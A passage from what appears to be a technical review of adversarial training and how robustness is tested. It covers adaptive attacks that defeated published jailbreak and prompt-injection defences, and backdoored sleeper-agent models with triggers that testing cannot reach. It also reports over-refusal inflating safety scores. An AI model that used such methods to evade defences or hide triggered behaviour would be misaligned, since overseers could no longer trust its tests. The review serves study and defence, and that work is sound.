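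A game with 64 levers shows the problem most clearly. One lever is correct, and the adversary decides whether to reveal it. The correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1 when the answer is visible, and these rewards become 10 and −10 when it is hidden. Guessing at random when the answer is hidden gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible. With the answer hidden, ReMiDi and robust PLR both chose the correct lever about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's policy always pulled the correct lever, but robust PLR's policy failed because it had hardly ever trained on such tasks.

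The researchers also trained simulated robots on a mixture of walking tasks and guessing tasks with very large rewards and penalties. The table gives the average reward over ten runs for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Low-reward adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

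Beukman and colleagues designed all these experiments to have high irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every task and partly because current estimates of regret are inaccurate. They expect stagnation to matter more as these estimates improve.

In theory, ReMiDi may need to solve as many games as there are tasks, although the experiments used only two to four buffers. The algorithm must also check whether a history could have occurred on an earlier task. The researchers did this by repeating the policy's actions on every stored task, which works only in a deterministic simulator. The theorems assume that each game reaches equilibrium. The single network could also forget earlier tasks because training does not return to them.

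### Subgame perfection for prompts

BLP resembles the older idea in game theory that a strategy should be optimal even in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. Subgame perfection, which Wen and colleagues adopted for MAGIC, is one version of this idea.

Let m(x) be the highest average score that the defender can earn on prompt x. The defender reads the prompt first, so it can choose its response to each prompt separately, and the value of the game, v, is the smallest m(x) over all prompts. The two conditions then require the following:

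- At a zero-sum equilibrium, the defender averages at least v on every prompt. It must do as well as possible only on the prompts the attacker actually sends, and those are prompts where m(x) equals v.
- At a subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender averages m(x) on every prompt.

Suppose the best available scores on three prompts are 0, 0.6 and 1, and the attacker sends only the first. A defender in an ordinary equilibrium may average 0 on each prompt, while a subgame perfect defender averages 0, 0.6 and 1. Both have a worst-case average of 0, so subgame perfection doesn't improve that bound. It improves answers to prompts the attacker never sends, and rules out the occasional unsafe answers to them that, as described earlier, an ordinary equilibrium allows.

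Wen and colleagues consider an exact subgame perfect equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, so MAGIC's alternating updates only approximate it. Good answers to prompts the attacker does not write depend on generalisation, as with any training method.

MAGIC's attacker also earns a bonus for correct formatting, so the full game is not exactly zero-sum. MAGIC's safety theorem still holds because it uses only the defender's half of the definition of subgame perfection. The bound for an ordinary equilibrium may fail, because the attacker could pass up a more damaging prompt to keep the bonus.

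The theorem also treats the score as a function of the prompt and the response, whereas in training, whether a refusal is correct depends on the original seed, which the defender does not see. If a harmful seed and a benign one can lead to the same prompt, the best answer depends on how likely each seed is, which depends on the attacker. The defender is then in the same position as the policy in the T-maze, and the equilibrium condition has to include beliefs, as the perfect Bayesian one does.

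### How the solver selects an equilibrium

When a game has many equilibria, the learning rule can determine which one training reaches. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) compared standard solvers on six small games whose equilibria are known exactly. One was R-NaD, the learning rule behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego at master level. Like magnetic mirror descent in the previous section, R-NaD pulls the policy towards a reference, but it periodically resets the reference to the current policy. Another was CFR+, a form of counterfactual regret minimisation that averages the strategies played during training.

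In one game, a player has two active actions and a safe action that always earns the value. Any strategy that plays the second action twice as often as the first, with each share small enough for the total to be 100%, is an equilibrium strategy. The solvers chose these mixtures:

| Solver | First action | Second action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD | 21.8% | 43.6% | 34.6% |
| CFR+ | 27.5% | 55.0% | 17.5% |

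R-NaD reached the equilibrium with the highest entropy, the one closest to playing all actions equally often. This equilibrium also has the smallest KL divergence from R-NaD's uniform starting reference. CFR+ moved slightly further from this equilibrium as training continued, so the difference between the two algorithms was not due to a lack of training.

Leal then generated 180 random games with a similar structure. Both solvers converged in 162 of them. R-NaD reached the highest-entropy equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ reached a lower-entropy one in 94%. In games with symmetric sets of equilibria, both solvers reached the same equilibrium.

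In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the choice of equilibrium can affect the payoff against imperfect opponents. The game's equilibria differ in how often the first player bluffs with the lowest card. R-NaD bluffed 18.0% of the time and CFR+ 6.8%. Both strategies are worth about −1/18 to the first player against a best response, as the theory requires. Against opponents who folded or called too often, R-NaD's strategy always did at least as well as CFR+'s. The largest gap was 0.0181, which is small in absolute terms but about a third of the size of the game's value.

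The advantage did not extend to the simpler games. In two of them, CFR+ did better against 17 of the 25 flawed opponents tested, and the gaps were between 0.003 and 0.008. A more random equilibrium is therefore not always better against a weak opponent.

### Steering with the reference policy

If the reference policy determines which equilibrium training reaches, a designer might be able to choose the equilibrium by choosing the reference. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested this in five small games with one adjustable feature, such as the bluffing rate. Training started with the reference at the desired equilibrium and then updated the reference as usual. After training, the feature's value differed from the target by 0.007 on average, and the median exploitability, summed over both players, was 0.00005.

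A further test started the policy and the reference at different bluffing rates, and training ended at the reference's rate both times. When the policy started at 5% and the reference at 30%, training ended at 30%, and when the two were swapped, it ended at 5%. Steering did not change how well the policy did against a best response, because every target was already an equilibrium.

Steering also failed in some cases. In one game, training aimed at 0.32 but reached 0.186, an equilibrium other than the intended one. When the steps were too large, some runs reached near-equilibrium policies scattered widely across the possible range, so low exploitability did not show that steering had worked. When the reference was fixed and was not an equilibrium, exploitability was between 0.08 and 0.25.

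Leal compares the reference with the initial model in the KL penalty of RLHF. The comparison suggests that, among equally robust language models, training may favour those that behave most like the initial model. If so, a designer should start from a model that already behaves well on prompts the attacker is unlikely to send.

The evidence for this is indirect. The games had between 2 and 12 decision situations, the networks had fewer than 800 parameters, and the calculations used exact payoffs instead of samples. Language model training is closer to the case where steering raised exploitability, because the initial model is unlikely to be an equilibrium of the attack game and the penalty for moving away from it usually stays in place. Nobody can list the equilibria of such a game, so a designer could not check which one training had reached.

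### Local solutions can have different values

The results so far assume a true equilibrium, but neural network training usually finds local solutions at best. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its parameters slightly. Different local solutions can have different values. Suppose the policy's worst-case loss has two local minima, with losses of 0.2 and 0.5. Training can stop at the second because every small change to the policy's parameters increases the loss.

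The adversary can also get stuck at a local optimum. If every slight variation on its attack does less damage, it may keep an attack that causes a loss of 0.3 even though a completely different one would cause a loss of 0.9. Training then appears to have converged at a loss of 0.3, but the policy's worst-case loss is 0.9.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that local Nash equilibrium is the wrong concept for adversarial training because it ignores the order of play, in which the designer commits to a policy and the adversary then responds. They define a local minimax point as one where the adversary cannot gain by a small move, and the designer cannot gain by a small change to the policy once the adversary makes its best small change in reply.

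Take the loss

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

where the policy chooses x and the adversary chooses y. At x = y = 0, the policy could reduce the loss to −x² by moving if y stayed at 0, so this is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the adversary replies with y = x, the loss becomes 3x², and the move has backfired. The point is therefore a local minimax point. With very small gradient steps, training settles there if the adversary's learning rate is higher than the policy's, and moves away if it is lower.

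This illustrates a general theorem by Jin and colleagues. As the adversary's learning rate becomes very large relative to the policy's, the stable end points of gradient training are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases, where the adversary's payoff has no curvature in some direction. This exception is serious for neural networks, which often have many parameters that can change without affecting the output. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) found in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that gradient methods often fail to converge to local minimax points in such cases.

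The policy with the lowest worst-case loss may not be a stationary point of gradient training. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the policy chooses x to minimize the loss 0.2xy − cos y, and the adversary chooses y between −2π and 2π to maximize it. The policy's best choice is x = 0, where the adversary does equally well with y = π or y = −π. If the adversary plays π, the policy can reduce the loss by lowering x, so training moves away from x = 0. The adversary then switches to −π, and the policy moves back. If the adversary instead plays each value half the time, the policy cannot reduce its expected loss by changing x, which is one reason to train against several adversaries.

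Local minimax points sometimes do not exist, and they are hard to find when they do. Bernasconi and colleagues proved their exponential lower bound for stationary points, which include every local Nash equilibrium and local minimax point of a smooth game. Looking for a weaker local solution than a Nash equilibrium therefore does not avoid the difficulty.

### Games that are not zero-sum

In AdvGame and GPT-Red, the attacker's payoff is not the exact negative of the defender's, so the games are general-sum. Even true equilibria of such games can have different values. In each cell below, the first number is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

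| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Defence 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Defence 1 with attack 1 is an equilibrium in which the defender earns 3, and defence 2 with attack 2 is one in which the defender earns 1. The strategies are also not interchangeable. If one run produces defence 1 and another produces attack 2, the defender earns 0 when the two are paired. A good result against the attacker from the same run is therefore weak evidence of how the defender will do against attackers from other runs.

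The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player earns 0.75, but both would earn more at either of the other equilibria. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) links this kind of inefficiency to instability, so learners tend to move away from such an equilibrium. It cannot arise in a zero-sum game, because no change can benefit both players.

Some learning rules select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) notes that earlier results of this kind often needed strong assumptions, such as only two players or the existence of an equilibrium without randomisation. It offers a rule for general finite games, and the players' exploration influences which equilibrium the rule selects. But total payoff is the wrong target for adversarial training, because it includes the attacker's gains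 as well as the defender's. In the table, both equilibria without randomisation have a total payoff of 4, although the defender earns three times as much in one as in the other.

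## Testing whether the trained policy is robust

A policy can do well against its training adversary without being robust. The two may have adapted to each other, like the robots described earlier that did well against their own adversaries and badly against adversaries from other runs. The adversary may also have stopped improving. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that when a safety proof describes an equilibrium, the guarantee holds only if training converges sufficiently. It lists as an open problem whether researchers can use learning theory to detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum. For now, the practical way to test robustness is to freeze the policy and attack it.

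### Fresh adversaries in Go

Go should be an easy setting for robustness because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is zero-sum. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studies KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier researchers had beaten KataGo with a "cyclic attack", in which the program fails to detect that a ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger. Novice players can easily learn to defend against this attack.

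KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The program then never lost to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much compute as the defence, and the adversary won 92% of games. They then tried nine rounds of alternating training, in which the program learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary learned to beat the latest program. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. They froze it and trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. This adversary won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, using another variant of the cyclic attack.

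Some intermediate programs looked more robust than they were. The adversaries trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth versions won relatively few games, but the ninth adversary could beat every version. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries got stuck in local minima. A designer who stopped after the fifth round would have seen good test results for a policy that the ninth adversary could beat.

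The compute a new adversary needs to beat the trained policy is also a useful measure of robustness. When the final program searched little before each move, a new adversary learned to beat it sooner than the original adversary had beaten the undefended program. When the final program searched more, it was harder to attack than the undefended one, so the nine rounds provided some protection.

### How much a fresh adversary can miss

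Once the policy is frozen, training an adversary against it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the adversary's opponent no longer changes. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested a poker agent this way and treats the result as a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because the adversary may miss weaknesses.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how loose this bound can be by attacking three very simple poker policies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. One adversary combined search with a neural network that learned by playing against the policy. The other was an established search method that relies on a poker-specific rule of thumb.

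| Policy under test | Share of exploitability found by the learned adversary | Share found by the poker-specific search |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each adversary found nearly all of the weakness in two of the policies but missed about a third of it in the other. The poker-specific search did well against the policy that always calls because its rule of thumb is based on an opponent who always calls. Each result is a lower bound on a policy's weakness, so a designer can run several adversaries and keep the worst result for the policy.

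Matches between trained policies can understate how exploitable a policy is, so they cannot replace this test. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent that lost to a strong strategy by 0.72 per game. A best response could have won far more against it, and the agent was slightly more exploitable than one that plays at random.

For language models, the tester also needs a capable attacker, one that has learned to exploit its target's weaknesses. Models with their safety training removed will write hostile prompts on request, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such models were not effective attackers, at least at the small sizes they tried.

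### Other kinds of attack and larger budgets

A test adversary of the same type as the training adversary may miss the same weaknesses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score text, including RLHF reward models. An attack that edits a rejected answer succeeds if the answer then outscores the preferred one, so the test is clear and needs no judge. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. For example, resistance to word substitutions did little to stop attacks that inserted whole sentences. Combining several kinds of training gave the best protection, even against attacks that one of them targeted.

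Tamber and colleagues let their editing attacks test 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, and found that models could look misleadingly robust under smaller attack budgets. A low reported attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

Comparing several defences requires a common attacker, because a defender tested only against the adversary from its own training can look strong when that adversary is weak. *CoER* (2026), which trains AI agents to resist prompt injection, tests every defender with the same attacker. The attacker's parameters stay fixed, but it revises its attack during each attempt. *DARWIN* (2026), which trains a filter for unsafe content against an evolving attacker, instead pairs attackers and filters from different stages. One late attacker succeeded 84% of the time against an early filter. Later filters resisted earlier attackers better,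 but new attacks continued to expose weaknesses.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides striking evidence that weak tests mislead. The researchers re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated attack with little compute.

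The new attacks were adaptive. In each round, the attacker proposed prompts, observed how the defended model responded, and used the results to write better ones. The researchers automated this loop in three ways, using gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, set no tight limit on compute, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

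The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model trained to resist injections had allowed only 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but it allowed 96% of the adaptive ones. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let more than 90% of the attacks through and the fourth let through 71%. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

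One of the defences, a detector of injected instructions, was trained with a minimax method, and its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every trial, and the model it protected then performed the attacker's task about as accurately as a model with no defence. Minimax training prepares a model for the attacks the training adversary can find, and the new attacker searched a different space of attacks.

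Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so their results do not rank the defences. None of the 12 was a chat model trained in self-play, so the study does not directly show how well Self-RedTeam or GPT-Red's defenders would do. Nasr and colleagues argue that training has produced meaningful robustness only when it optimises the attacks inside the training loop, and only against that class of attacks. They also warn against treating their attacks as a benchmark to pass, since a defence could learn to stop only those attacks.

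### Independent judges

A language model's measured attack success rate also depends on the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judge models with human labels on responses from four language models under several kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Earlier studies had found that judges agreed closely with people, but those studies used ordinary responses, not the garbled or evasive text that attacks often produce.

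The human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of those 6,642 responses harmful. Many of the responses came from attacks that try thousands of variations, so this sample does not give the error rate of an ordinary evaluation. It also provides little evidence about how often a judge misses harmful responses.

Repeated attempts make false alarms much more serious. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attacker that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed at least once, even if every response is harmless. The paper suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. A judge used in training is a particularly poor choice for the final test, because the policy may have learned to exploit its mistakes. As shown earlier, different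 judges can give quite different results for the same Self-RedTeam model.

### Lost capability and unnecessary refusals

A policy can resist every attack by doing nothing useful, so *CoER* counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it and the attack fails. GPT-Red's training uses a similar safeguard. The *CoER* test set of 1,512 cases includes 157 with no attack, which show whether the defence interferes with normal work.

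*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two commercial models and reports attack success rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5, but much of the apparent improvement came from Fable 5 declining to engage. The rate then rose to 8.19% in a point release, so a good result for one version may not apply to the next. Adaptive attacks again succeeded far more often than fixed ones.

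### A certificate for unseen requirements

Attacks can show that a policy fails somewhere, but they do not show how common the failures are. Random sampling can limit that frequency. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a test for requirements that were not part of training. As in proxy-boosting, each requirement has its own examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and a threshold. The test has three steps:

1. Fix the model before drawing any test data.
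2. Draw n requirements at random from the full population, and k fresh examples for each.
3. Accept the model only if its average loss on the examples is within the threshold for every requirement.

To certify with confidence 1 − δ that the model misses at most a share ε of requirements by more than γ, it is enough to take

k = log 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2 log(1/δ) / ε

rounded up. For 95% confidence that the model misses at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1, this gives 35 examples for each of 600 requirements, or 21,000 examples in total.

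To see why this works, suppose that the model misses more than 1% of requirements by over 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities is far from its expected value. The probability that 35 examples fail to reveal such a miss is therefore at most exp(−2 × 35 × 0.1²), or about 0.5. Each randomly drawn requirement then has at least about a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance of revealing a miss. The probability that the model passes all 600 requirements is thus at most about 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

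The 95% is the chance of rejecting a bad model, not the chance that an accepted model is good. If nearly all the candidates are bad, many that pass may be bad too. A designer who tests ten bad models, with fresh requirements each time, has up to a 40% chance of accepting at least one. Adjusting a model after it fails and testing it again on the same requirements invalidates the certificate.

The test can also reject good models. Suppose every threshold is a 10% failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 1% on each requirement has about a 78% chance of passing all 600. At 2%, the chance falls to about 5%, although the model is still well within every threshold.

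The certificate applies to requirements drawn from the sampled distribution, not to those an adversary would choose. A model can receive it even if it fails completely on up to 1% of requirements, and an attacker needs to find only one of these. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that their analysis does not cover a generator that adapts its requirements to the model's behaviour. The attacks therefore complement the certificate by giving a lower limit on how bad failures can be, while the certificate gives an upper limit on how often they occur in a known population.

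### Inputs that an adversary cannot produce

Some failures may escape both kinds of test. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives the example of a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are unknown. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce such an input. The same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to create.

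Even failures that occur at random are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in N tests, and that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in the next M uses is then M/(N + M + 1). After a million successful tests, that probability is about 50% for the next million uses and 99.9% for the next billion. The calculation also assumes that testing and use follow the same distribution, which is false if the failure depends on something that appears only in use.

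In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a backdoor, which is a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They deliberately gave language models backdoors, including one triggered by a sign that the year was 2024. The behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and the last of these could even strengthen it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as training that taught the models to conceal their behaviour better. A simpler explanation is that adversarial training penalises harmful responses only to the prompts that the adversary finds, so a model can avoid the penalty by responding harmfully only to the exact trigger.

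The experiment did not show that such behaviour arises on its own. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) later reported that common methods for correcting a model can leave similar bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, even though nobody planted a trigger.

Later researchers have also looked for triggers without searching through inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent that could inspect a model's fine-tuning data identified the exact trigger. About half of the 12,000 training examples contained it, so this was an easy case. Others have tried to remove the backdoor directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors in a model and removes one at a time to see whether the others weaken.

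### Relaxed and latent adversarial training

Relaxed adversarial training, which Paul Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, lets the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. The description could be "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". For a description X, the model's penalty is roughly

P(X is true of an input in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given X)

and the adversary looks for the X that makes this largest. The first factor keeps the adversary from concentrating on situations that will never occur. The second is hard to estimate, because nobody can run the model on an input that nobody can write. The overseer therefore has to inspect how the model works internally. Hubinger's proposed overseer is a more capable version of the model itself, so it too has to be trustworthy.

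Latent adversarial training is a more practical method. The adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. A trigger can only affect the response through these activations, so the adversary may be able to reproduce its effect without discovering the trigger. Let f be the earlier layers, g the later ones, y a good response to prompt x and ỹ a bad one. In the targeted version, the adversary chooses a change d to minimise

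loss(g(f(x) + d), ỹ), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

and training then adjusts the model to minimise loss(g(f(x) + d), y). The limit ε is necessary because a large enough change could force any response. In the untargeted version, the adversary simply tries to make the good response less likely. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted version to remove backdoors and defend against types of attack held out from training.

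*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests the targeted version on five language models with backdoors. The training used examples of the general kind of harmful response but not the triggers. For four of the backdoors, the table gives scores from a reward model for safe responses, where higher is safer. Ordinary training here means direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

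| Backdoor | Trigger present, original | Trigger present, ordinary training | Trigger present, latent adversarial training | No trigger, latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| 2 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| 3 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| 4 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Latent adversarial training did far better than ordinary training in every case, but the last two columns show that the triggers still made responses less safe, especially for the third backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, however, and the UK AI Security Institute still lists as an open problem whether relaxed or latent adversarial training can reliably remove backdoors planted through training data.

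The method also improved resistance to jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, the most effective of six attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model and 13.5% after training on refusals. Adding adversarial changes to the model's input representations and activations during this training reduced the rate to 6.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of the researchers' own set of harmless requests. Yet the Self-RedTeam researchers tested a Llama model with latent adversarial training, and it answered almost none of XSTest's harmless questions. This may not be the same model, but the contrast shows why over-refusal, like robustness, needs an independent test.

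Sheshadri and colleagues also used brief retraining to test whether a model had lost an unwanted capability. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them on two examples for up to 20 steps. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance after standard unlearning methods and 59.9% after the same methods with latent adversarial training. Much of the knowledge was probably still in the models in both cases.
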